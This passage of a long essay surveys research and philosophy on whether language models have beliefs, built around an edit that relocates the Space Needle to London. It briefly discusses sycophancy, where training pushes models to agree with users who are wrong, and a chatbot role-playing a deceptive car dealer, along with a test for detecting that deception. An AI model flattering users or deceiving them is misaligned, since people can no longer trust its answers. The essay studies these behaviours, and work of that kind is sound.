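After ten edits, more than nine in ten answers to unrelated questions about the same subjects had changed, whichever method the researchers used. But editing made answers more consistent across different wordings of a question. On zsRE questions that a model had got wrong, agreement rose from 61.4% to 94.5% after a SLAG edit. Ordinary gradient descent reached 94.4%, so SLAG's special training accounts for little of the gain.

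The researchers also mapped which beliefs depended on which. They reversed the model's verdict on each of 10,444 true or false claims in turn and recorded every other verdict that changed. They found no clear reason why some claims were connected and others were not. One part of the map, for example, contains claims about Middle-earth, the Chrysler Building and the date of Bessie Smith's death. In a consistent set of beliefs, if changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, then changing A should change C. This held 66.6% of the time for the 10,444 claims and 24.4% of the time in another collection.

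Hase and colleagues concluded that models of this size had belief-like qualities only to a limited degree, and thought that larger ones might be more consistent. They acknowledged taking a shortcut by counting a belief as changed whenever the model's top answer changed, ignoring changes in the underlying probabilities. This shortcut matters a lot if those probabilities combine the views of several speakers.

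### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas (2022) replied to Hase's group in a footnote to *Language Models as Agent Models*. Because the people who wrote a model's training text have incompatible beliefs, he saw no reason to expect the model as a whole, rather than the authors it imitates, to have a belief about any proposition. If he is right, trying to make a model's beliefs consistent wrongly treats the beliefs of many people as those of one.

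He illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions between them. The three types are equally common. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Many of the articles are coherent, although the encyclopedia as a whole is not.

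Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small language model on them without author labels. The model was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary called the hidden state. Of the new articles he sampled from it, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and 36% only with type O. The model had roughly reproduced the even split among the authors. If it had picked propositions without regard to who was writing, many more articles would have mixed the two sets and fitted only type O.

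Andreas next trained a probe on the hidden state at the fifth token of each article. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy in articles it had not seen. To check that the model used this information, he averaged the hidden states from type A articles and started the model from that average. 89% of the resulting samples were type A propositions, and the rest were type O. So the model had learned from text alone to represent the type of author, and changing this representation changed what it wrote. Andreas considered the model not to be an agent of any type, since its samples did not agree with one another, though it could easily be made to act like a type A agent.

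Real authors have reasons for writing, which Andreas described with the belief-desire-intention model, a standard way to represent an agent. The agent has beliefs about the state of the world and desires about which states would be better. From these it forms intentions. When it intends to communicate something, the resulting action is an utterance. A collection of text then arises in three steps:

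(B, D) ~ p(agent)

I ~ p(intention | B, D)

U ~ p(utterance | I)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". A population supplies authors with beliefs B and desires D, each author forms an intention I, and the intention produces a text U. Training shows the model only U, but the model can predict U better if it infers B, D and I. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person with this belief would think, although hardly anyone who contributed to its training text holds it. The model narrows the set of possible authors with each new word, rather than choosing one in advance, until the context constrains what the remaining authors could believe.

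Andreas collected evidence that larger models do something similar. For example, Belinda Li and colleagues gave BART and T5 descriptions of simple laboratory procedures and altered the activations that represented a beaker. When they changed its represented state from full to empty, the models never produced an instruction to pour it out. This was also an edit in a loose sense, but it changed only temporary activations about one beaker in one text.

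His other main example was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about urban legends and misconceptions to which the most common answer on the internet is false. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, though 42% were still wrong. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the truthful share to below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, and the model's weights were the same throughout, so a wrong answer under one prompt did not show that the model lacked the right one.

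Andreas's objection doesn't account for everything that Hase and colleagues found. Their models had been trained further on one set of approved answers, which presumably left less room for imitating authors who disagree. Many of the inconsistencies also appeared after very slight changes of wording, such as asking what Mary Lowe Good was the "winner of" instead of which "award" she had "received". Such a small change seems unlikely to make a model switch to an author with different beliefs, so unreliability is a simpler explanation. Andreas himself described the models of 2022 as error-prone, and he allowed that a model in a suitable context has beliefs in the same sense that a robot's planning program does.

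### Simulators and role play

The pseudonymous writer janus had reached a similar view a few months earlier in *Simulators* (2022), an essay about OpenAI's GPT models. The essay describes GPT as a simulator, a system that has learned how text tends to continue and can carry forward any process described in text. It calls the characters in that text simulacra. They may have beliefs and goals, but they disappear when the scene changes, several can exist at once, and none of them is the simulator.

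The essay compares GPT to the laws of physics. The laws govern everything a student does, but her wrong answer on an exam is evidence about her knowledge, not about the laws. Another student, subject to the same laws, may get the question right. In the same way, janus argued, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about the character that a particular prompt produced, and a different prompt may produce a character who knows the answer. GPT should also reproduce mistakes where a human writer would make them.

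Some people who used GPT a lot came to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replied that an agent who cared about predicting text should try to make the text more predictable, for instance by steering it towards easy material. GPT's training wouldn't encourage this, because during training the model's predictions never affect the text it has to predict next. On this view, GPT plays roles without being an agent that cares about playing them.

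janus cautioned that the exam example does not transfer directly from physics to GPT, because laws and the things they govern play different parts in the two cases. One difference is especially important for editing. The laws of physics contain nothing about the Space Needle, whereas a model's weights do contain information about it. Changing the weights is therefore more like changing the laws than like correcting one student, and it could affect every character whose answers draw on the same information.

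Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied these ideas to chatbots. They suggested that we can use ordinary words such as "believes" about the character a chatbot plays, without attributing beliefs to the chatbot itself. A developer typically starts the conversation with hidden text describing a helpful assistant, and the model continues it as such an assistant would. The model is closer to an improvising actor than to one who learns a single part and then performs it. Shanahan and colleagues describe it as maintaining many possible characters and ruling some out as the conversation goes on.

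They explain this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes or no questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot told to think of an object doesn't choose one and only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the human player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If she regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a completely different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could overcome this limitation by recording its choice in a hidden monologue.

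Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which claims that France are the champions. They think the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, when France won, and that this person would believe the claim but the chatbot does not.

They also explain how to tell such a mistake from other false statements. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers if the user regenerates its reply several times. One that says something false "in good faith" will keep giving much the same answer, because it has "incorrect information encoded in its weights". A chatbot playing a deceiver may also answer consistently, but its answers should depend on what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about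 its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A user can detect this kind of deception by playing both buyers and comparing the answers.

By this test, a successful Space Needle edit produces a mistake made in good faith, because the reply places the tower in London however often the user regenerates it. The comparison with twenty questions fails here, since the chatbot's secret object varies only because nothing has fixed it, and the weights do fix the tower's location. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator has no beliefs of its own, "not even simulated versions". Yet if every honest character a model plays relies on the same stored information, and editing that information changes all their answers, it functions partly as a belief.

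One answer is that belief takes more than stored information. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) writes that a simple chatbot cannot check its words against the world and change them accordingly, an ability he considers central to belief in the fullest sense. He adds that we can speak more literally of beliefs in systems that can consult the outside world, such as a chatbot with a web browser. This access complicates installing a false belief, because a system edited to place the Space Needle in another city may look it up and find that it is in Seattle.

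Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds limited their argument to models that had only been pretrained. They said it was unclear how far the argument applied to models trained further on human feedback, where the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down.

### Truthful authors as a group

Researchers can train probes to separate true statements from false ones, which is puzzling if a model represents only what particular authors believe. Nobody labels the pretraining text as true or false, and no author is right about everything. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Authors who tend to be truthful also resemble one another in other ways, such as writing formally or agreeing on certain facts. A model can learn to recognise this group and then predict that its members will be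 truthful on a new topic. Joshi and colleagues call the group's shared traits a persona, so in their usage the BBC and the New York Times have the same persona.

They first looked for signs that a model adopts a truthful or untruthful persona before it answers. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model further trained to follow instructions, and recorded its activations as it processed each one. A probe then predicted from these activations alone whether the coming answer would be truthful. Its best F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, was about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The score rose as the probe had access to more of the question. On the instruction that preceded every question, the probe did no better than chance.

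They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on the others. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the training could not have taught it the test answers. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful still rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on the same number of questions and answers from two ordinary collections brought no improvement. A fifth of the available training examples worked as well as all of them, as one would expect if the model already had a truthful persona and only needed to switch to it.

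Simpler explanations could account for part of this gain. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca could have improved by learning to say no more often. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on falsehoods reduced it to 30.7%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

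The researchers trained small models on arithmetic to test whether the grouping of authors matters. Each equation began with a symbol for its author, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful author usually wrote 5 as the result for 3 and 2, and an untruthful author usually wrote 1. In one version of the data, two authors were nearly always truthful and two hardly ever were. In another, each author was truthful about different operators, so no author was truthful in general. Probes predicted whether the model's answers were truthful better in the version with a truthful group.

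In another experiment, the data showed some authors using only three of the four operators. When the data also included a group of truthful authors, the model predicted that an author who had been truthful about those three would be truthful about the fourth. Without such a group, the model had no general concept of truth to apply and could only extend the habits of similar authors. It predicted that the same author would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the author who most resembled him elsewhere in the data was wrong about it.

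The researchers then tested whether the model identifies the author first and works out only that author's answer, or works out both answers and selects one. They trained probes on the activations just before the result. Whichever author was writing, the probes recovered the true answer at least 91% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation scored below 48% and about 25%. Joshi and colleagues inferred that the model computes both answers and outputs the one that fits the author. They suggested that post-training may make models more truthful because it only has to change which answer the model outputs.

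The experiments used four-layer models and labelled authors, but ordinary text rarely comes with such labels. They also don't show what large models use to recognise truthful authors. If large models rely mostly on formal style, they would treat a falsehood written in that style as true. Even so, the experiments suggest that further training can greatly change how often a model's statements are true without changing what it has stored about any topic.

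### Two edits with the same result

An edit to a model with many authors could therefore work in at least two ways. If x is the prompt, y an answer and a one of the authors who might be writing, then

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

The formula multiplies, for each author, the probability that this author is writing by the probability that they would give the answer, and then adds up these products across all authors.

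In this example, which uses invented numbers, only two authors could be writing the sentence that begins "The Space Needle is in". A reliable author has a weight of 0.8 and continues with "London" with probability 0.01. A fiction writer has a weight of 0.2 and continues with "London" with probability 0.95. The model's overall probability for "London" is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198.

A researcher now wants to raise this to about 0.90. She could keep both authors' opinions fixed and raise the fiction writer's weight to 0.95, or keep the weights fixed and raise the reliable author's probability to 0.8875.

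| | Before the edit | More weight on the fiction writer | A new opinion for the reliable author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the reliable author | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Weight of the fiction writer | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Reliable author's probability for "London" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8875 |
| Fiction writer's probability for "London" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "London" after the original prompt | 0.198 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
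| "London" after a prompt that fixes the reliable author | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8875 |

The usual test of an edit, which repeats the original prompt, can't distinguish these two edits. By the standard of Hase and colleagues, both have changed the model's belief, because "London" is now the top answer. Yet putting more weight on the fiction writer only makes the model more likely to imitate that writer, without changing either author's opinion about the tower. An edit could also combine the two changes in many ways. With equal weights for the two authors, for instance, the reliable author would need a probability of 0.85.

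A researcher can distinguish the two edits by using a prompt that fixes the author, such as a request for an entry in a reference book on landmarks, which a fiction writer is unlikely to have written. With this prompt, the probability of "London" drops back to 0.01 if the edit only increased the fiction writer's weight, but stays at 0.8875 if it changed the reliable author's opinion.

In practice, no prompt completely determines which author the model imitates, and this can make the result harder to interpret. The edit took the fiction writer from a quarter as likely as the reliable author to nineteen times as likely, multiplying his odds by 76. Suppose it does the same with every prompt, and that the reference-book prompt gave him a 1% chance of being the author before the edit. His chance would then rise to 43%, and the probability of "London" would be 0.42. If the edit had changed the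 reliable author's opinion instead, that probability would be 0.89. The two edits remain distinguishable, but a researcher who saw only the 0.42 might take it for a half-changed opinion.

If an edit made the model imitate fiction writers in general, the model should also become less accurate about unrelated topics, such as the boiling point of water. Joshi and colleagues found that training Alpaca on false answers made it less truthful about unrelated topics. ROME usually leaves answers about similar subjects unchanged, which is evidence against a general shift. But the edit could still change which kind of author the model imitates only on prompts about the edited subject.

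The formula alone does not show that a model represents authors, because one can split any probability into weighted parts in countless ways. If the model does represent them, an author who writes like a reference book about towers should write the same way about bridges, and a researcher should be able to add or remove that author by changing something in the model. Andreas showed this for his toy encyclopedia. In the original experiments, the evidence for ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL comes mostly from short prompts that do not indicate who is writing.

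Post-training may also change the sum itself by giving nearly all the weight to one author, the Assistant. The persona selection model of 2026 rests on roughly this picture. If the Assistant answers almost every prompt, the model's probability for "London" almost equals the Assistant's, and an edit can hardly change one without the other. A simulator theorist can still say that the belief belongs to the Assistant rather than the model, but the difference no longer shows in ordinary conversation. To test for it, a researcher would have to make the model play another character and see whether that character also puts the tower in London.

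## 2024: arguments for and against beliefs of the model's own

If post-training makes the Assistant the speaker in nearly every conversation, the Assistant's beliefs are hard to tell apart from the model's. But the model's writing may not express any beliefs, and philosophers, linguists and social scientists discussed whether it does in 2024 and 2025. Some defended a broader form of the database view, which holds that a language model is like a library. Others argued that contact with the world, a capacity for action or training for truth could give a model beliefs.

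### Language models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik classes language models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies, which let people use what others have found out. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argue that the models can imitate millions of writers and help people find what is already known, but don't innovate.

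Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model condenses a vast body of text, losing detail as it does so. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the technology, with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues think large models are fundamentally different from agents, which perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. They attribute made-up answers to the models having "no conception of truth and falsity". They suggest that we are tempted to see models as agents because people have always used fictional characters to pass on information.

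The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, was blunter on his blog. His *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) describes a model as a probability distribution over text, fitted to a huge collection of documents. In his account, a prompt selects part of that distribution, and the reply is a sample of what tends to come next. The model can answer new prompts because it treats different-looking contexts as similar. Telling it to be an agent only produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He denies that models have beliefs, desires or intentions, and he thinks worrying that they will become uncontrollable makes as much sense as having nightmares about a card catalogue. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which he wrote with Henry Farrell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls it a category error to regard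 large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

On this view, a researcher who edits the Space Needle's location in a model has changed a card in the catalogue. The card is now an inaccurate record of what people wrote, since hardly anyone wrote that the tower is in London, but the catalogue has no false belief.

Shalizi's description of what a model computes leaves open whether some of that computation amounts to believing. Dennett was willing to credit a good chess computer with beliefs, even though it only follows its program. The description also fits pretraining better than post-training. Shalizi himself notes that human feedback trains a model, to some extent, toward a different distribution from that of the original text.

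### How a new sentence can inherit its meaning

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are like libraries. They first defend this view against the objection that language models constantly write new sentences, whereas a library holds only sentences that somebody wrote. They then raise another objection, which they find harder to answer.

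Their defence distinguishes basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words refer to the poet, and they have basic meaning because she has beliefs and intentions. Printed copies of her sentence also refer to him, but their meaning is derivative because it comes from what she wrote. If a loose page blew into a photocopier that was running by accident, the copies would still be about Shakespeare. A library has no beliefs or intentions, so if a model is like a library, its output can have only derivative meaning.

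Lederman and Mahowald use n-gram models, which generate each word based on the n − 1 words before it, to work out how far such meaning extends. If n is 1,000, the model in effect copies passages from its source text, and its output means what the passages meant. If n is 1, the model copies single words at random, regardless of the preceding words. Each word keeps its meaning, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, but the string as a whole means nothing. Even if it happened to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it would mean no more than sand blown by the wind into the shape of that sentence. Models that use only the previous one or two words are borderline cases.

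So a new sentence has to inherit more than the meanings of its words. A program that swaps the name in a human sentence for another might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original. Preserving grammar isn't always enough, though. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model must pass on intelligibility. As a rough test, they ask whether a model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and whether one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They think today's models clearly pass the first half and very probably the second.

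On this account, a sentence's meaning does not depend on whether it is true. "The Space Needle is in London" can therefore be as meaningful as the correct sentence, even if the model does not believe it. The words come from people who wrote about towers and cities. The researcher who made the edit combined them, so if anyone is making a claim about the tower, it is the researcher.

### Names that the training text never used

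The harder objection concerns the use of a new name to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", born in the 18th century, who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre. The training text presumably never calls him Marion Starlight, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from that text.

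In a second task, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the picture's parts and uses those names to describe it. Here even the things named are new. Lederman and Mahowald did not run this task, but they expected models to succeed, based on related experiments, and asked what success would imply.

If the invented names do refer to something, a defender of the library view has to find a person whose beliefs and intentions give them their reference. The training text is ruled out, which leaves four candidates:

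- **The raters in post-training.** Their goals may have shaped the model's use of words. But a model that had only been pretrained could probably manage the task well enough for its names to refer too.
- **The developers.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers meant every reading to stand for one. But suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.
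- **The user.** She may intend the name to refer to whoever the description fits. But if a program that generated prompts at random hit on the same request, the reply would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that words can get their meaning from how readers would understand them. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but a reader can also understand a sentence in windblown sand, and the theory has to explain why that one is meaningless.

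A defender could also say that the invented names mean nothing, at the cost of denying that apparently meaningful text has a meaning.

The simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation predicts how the model will answer further questions, such as where Starlight died. If interpretationism is true, the naming cases are direct evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, though they don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true.

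How much the naming cases should raise someone's confidence that models have beliefs depends on the credences involved. Suppose a philosopher has a credence of 0.3 in interpretationism. The naming cases raise her credence that models have beliefs from 0.4 to 0.6 on the assumption that interpretationism is true, and leave it at 0.1 on the assumption that it is false. Her overall credence then rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The conclusion also implies little about what models are like, because rabbits and spiders have beliefs too, as Lederman and Mahowald point out.

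The game of twenty questions gives a reason for caution, because GPT-4 may not have settled on Robespierre when it introduced Marion Starlight. A researcher could test this by keeping the first clue and regenerating the rest several times. If Starlight became Robespierre in some versions and Marie Antoinette in others, no intention fixed the name at the start, although the finished description might still fit only one person. A simulator theorist would add that any intention belongs to the puzzle-setter the model is imitating.

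*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests a test for reference that doesn't require first deciding what a model intends. Others can check whether a speaker can use a name across contexts, distinguish its bearer from similar cases, accept correction and make the same point in other words. GPT-4's use of "Marion Starlight" would pass if the model could keep Starlight apart from Danton under questioning. An interpretationist would count the same behaviour as evidence of belief, so the two accounts may share a test and differ only over what explains a pass.

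A researcher could also apply the naming task to the Space Needle by having the edited model invent a name for the tower and then asking, using that name, which currency its visitors need. ROME builds its key from the words "Space Needle", so the new name would not directly trigger the edit. If the model still answered pounds, a researcher could have predicted that answer by attributing to it the belief that the tower is in London, but not from a description of the edit.

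### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues approach the question from the nature of belief. Their dictionary and snow tracks show that carrying information is not enough for knowledge or belief. They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states do represent the world, and ask whether any of those states is a belief. Their argument that a pretrained model has none goes like this:

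1. A belief that is false is defective for that reason alone, whatever other benefits it brings. Truth is its standard of correctness.
2. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states so that they help to predict the training text.
3. Such a state is therefore defective if it makes the predictions worse. Being false does not by itself make it defective.
4. So none of the states of a purely pretrained model is a belief.

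This holds even if the model has learned a world model, a connected representation of the things and people its training text is about. An accurate world model will usually help with prediction, but a simpler, inaccurate one might sometimes help more. If most writers repeat the myth that Napoleon was unusually short, a state that represents him that way predicts their sentences better than a correct one would. The state has then fulfilled its function of predicting text, even though a belief with the same content would have failed because it is false.

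Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which a model's states could acquire truth as a standard. Raters in post-training can reward truthful answers, so that training selects states partly for their contribution to truth. A camera can make the states respond to what is in front of it, as sight does for us. Developers can also pretrain the model on text chosen for its truth. Text that is true by luck isn't enough, because a state's standard depends on what the state is supposed to do.

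The last route has the odd consequence that two identical models trained on identical text could differ in whether they are candidates for having beliefs. If one team chose the text because it was true and the other because it was cheap, only the first team's model would qualify. Lederman and Mahowald rejected the developers' intentions as a source of meaning because of a very similar case. A defender can answer that functions often depend on history. A lump of tissue that formed by chance in the shape of a heart would not have the function of pumping blood, however well it pumped.

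Evolution poses a more serious difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues' argument. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, and true beliefs are only a means to that. If this process can still make truth the standard for a person's states, it is unclear why training for prediction could not do the same for a model's. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point against the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which merely reproduce patterns in text. A model can predict the words of a physics textbook more easily if it tracks some physics, so training to predict can select for tracking the world. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that perception, unlike text prediction, has the function of being accurate, but then they need to explain how selection for survival gave perception that function and why selection for prediction could not do the same. Without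 such an explanation, the line between pretraining and post-training is less sharp than their argument requires.

If the distinction between pretrained models and models post-trained for truthfulness holds, much of the early research on editing changed no beliefs. Meng and colleagues, for example, tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, which had only been pretrained. In a model post-trained for truthfulness, the same kind of edit could install the belief that the Space Needle is in London, but that belief would be defective from the start by its own standard of correctness.

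### Whether training for approval aims at truth

The post-training route works only if the reward selects for truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Goldstein and Levinstein say that post-training teaches models to tell people what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Suppose raters know the answers to 90 questions out of 100 and share a misconception about the other ten. They will approve all 100 answers from a model whose internal state tracks their opinions, but only 90 from one whose state tracks the truth. Training will therefore favour the state that tracks opinions, though both states lead to the same answers on the 90 questions the raters know.

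Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar problem about toads from the philosophy of biology. A toad's perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving things, and these states help it catch flies. On Karen Neander's account, the states represent small, dark, moving things, even though flies are what feed the toad. If we treat the model the same way, its states have the function of matching what raters approve. A misconception that the model shares with raters would then count as a success, but a false belief cannot be a success.

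But honest mistakes by raters need not stop training from directing a model at truth. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that human trainers pass on a standard directed at truth. A pupil whose teacher makes errors is still trying to get the right answer, and our own beliefs come from fallible teachers and senses. Sycophancy is a harder case, because a rater who marks an answer down for contradicting her isn't trying to reward truth. If users who insist that the Space Needle is in London give better ratings to replies that agree with them, training pushes the model to agree with users even when they are wrong.

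But a flattering reply doesn't prove that the model lacks a belief. A courtier who agrees with the king may know that the king is wrong. The small models that Joshi and colleagues trained on arithmetic worked out the true answer even when they then wrote the false one. So sycophancy is good evidence that a model's replies are partly shaped to win approval, but weaker evidence about its internal states. To learn about those states, a researcher would have to present the same question as coming from users with opposite opinions and check whether anything inside the model stays the same.

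For now, the post-training argument shows only that a model could acquire beliefs through training, not that any given model has. It is most convincing when developers check answers by something other than a person's approval, for example by running a program the model has written. Such training does little to reward accuracy about facts like the location of a tower.

### Contact with the world

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Murray Shanahan (2024) says he never meant to claim that merely predicting the next word prevents language models from having beliefs. His concern is what a system can do once it is in use. He asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and ranks systems by how many reservations the word needs.

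Shanahan starts with the language model alone, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Talk of its beliefs is therefore misleading, though we can speak of the knowledge encoded in it. A simple chatbot does behave. It is natural to say that ChatGPT thinks you wrote a certain paper, and saying so helps to make sense of what it writes next. But a simple chatbot cannot go and see whether the pot over there is full of water. Shanahan suggests that talk of belief belongs primarily to situations like this, where somebody looks, finds something out, and then speaks and acts differently. Talk of belief needs fewer reservations for systems that take in images, fewer still for those that can also retrieve web pages or run programs, and fewest for those that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world.

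One objection is that reading is also a way of finding things out. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end, without ever seeing what they write about. If one of them invents a catapult, Bender and Koller argue, the octopus can't understand what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they think a clever enough one could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that cats are indirectly a cause of a model's states about cats, because they caused people to write about them. These points are a fair answer to the claim that models cannot represent the world, but a weaker answer to Shanahan, who asks whether a system can check a particular claim and behave differently afterwards.

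By his criterion, the edited model becomes more interesting once it has a camera. A robot running the model could be asked where it is while standing at the foot of the Space Needle, in sight of Puget Sound. If it looked around and withdrew "London", its behaviour would resemble the original case of belief. But without some record of the visit, it would say "London" again in the next conversation.

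In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that store observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them which activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in such an agent's memory file are the best candidates for its beliefs, because those sentences guide what it plans and does.

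A researcher could then change the agent's belief about the Space Needle by rewriting one line of text, without changing the model's weights. Those weights would still favour Seattle, so the agent might use the new line when planning a trip but revert to Seattle in small talk. The belief would also literally be a record in a database. A stored record could count as a belief if the system that reads it uses it in the right way, so the agent and database views need not exclude each other.

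### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein split the question into whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether models are disposed to act in ways that those states would explain. They are confident about the first. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation.

| Condition | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein cite |
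|---|---|
| The states carry information about the world | Probes could read the Othello board from a model's activations |
| The states affect behaviour | Altering the represented board changed the moves the model predicted |
| The states take part in recognisable reasoning | A model learning a kind of clock arithmetic first memorised answers, then learned a general method and dropped the memorised ones |
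| The structure of the states matches what they represent | After examples that linked shades of red to numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could link blues to their codes |
| A process of selection produced the states | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce error |

One of their examples is relevant to the Space Needle edit. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on Llama-2 models and found that the activations for a place's name encode its location, in the same way for cities and landmarks. A researcher could run such a probe before and after the edit. If the probe's estimate of the tower's location moved from the north-western United States to London, the edit would have changed a representation of where the tower is. If the estimate stayed in the United States even though the model wrote "London", the edit would have changed little more than the model's answer.

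The evidence on action is thinner. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that one version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had been the responder, and a later version, as responder, asked for less after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as a sign that models can take other agents into account when planning, but consider the data inconclusive. An earlier round also changes the text in the model's context, which could shift its answers without any planning.

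Goldstein and Levinstein also offer two possible replies to the threat of instability. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or a single agent might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without changing its beliefs.

The edited model writes "London" in one conversation and books a flight to Seattle in another. If the first reply is right, two short-lived agents disagree, which is close to the simulator view. On this reading, the edit changed what some of these agents start out believing. If the second reply is right, one of the answers misrepresents what the model believes, and behaviour alone may not show which one. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists here, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states but much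 less behavioural evidence than they have about people.

### Who answers for an inconsistency

On the library view, people are responsible for a model's errors, as they are for a misprint in a book. Farrell and colleagues point out that earlier technologies acquired institutions to temper their effects, such as editors, peer review and libel law for print. If the edited model sends a tourist to the wrong continent, the responsibility would lie with the researcher who made the edit and the company that released it.

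These people can still be responsible even if the model has beliefs of its own, just as an employer can still owe a customer a refund when an employee was confused. The agent view also allows the criticism that the model itself is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A toaster is arational because no standards of rationality apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet standards that do apply to her.

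Hofweber and colleagues think humans should be consistent because we learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. A pretrained model learns from text that contains many, so it may be right to reproduce them. A model post-trained for truth is expected both to be consistent and to reproduce its training text. They conclude that it is hard to tell whether such a model's contradictions are lapses of rationality or faithful copies of the text. To find out, they propose training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

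The Space Needle edit avoids part of this problem, because the researcher knows where "London" came from. The training text overwhelmingly puts the tower in Seattle, so if the model's task is to reproduce that text, it should produce the flight to Seattle, which is also the correct answer. Consistency alone would allow either city, as long as both answers used the same one. A model that aimed at both truth and consistency would do best to reject the edit, which is the opposite of what the researcher counts as success. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model should be consistent after an edit however the change came about, but the edit gives the model no reason to resolve the conflict in favour of London.

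Whether the model can be blamed for leaving the conflict in place depends on what it can do. Grace Helton's argument about belief, as Goldstein and Levinstein present it, relies on the principle that we are obliged to do only what we can. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier answer and correct it, so it can be criticized if it writes that the tower is in London and then books the flight to Seattle. It cannot compare answers from separate conversations unless someone has given it a memory, and it cannot alter its own weights. The people who run the model are responsible for finding and fixing inconsistencies of that kind.

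## 2024: whether changing a model's weights can count as revising a belief

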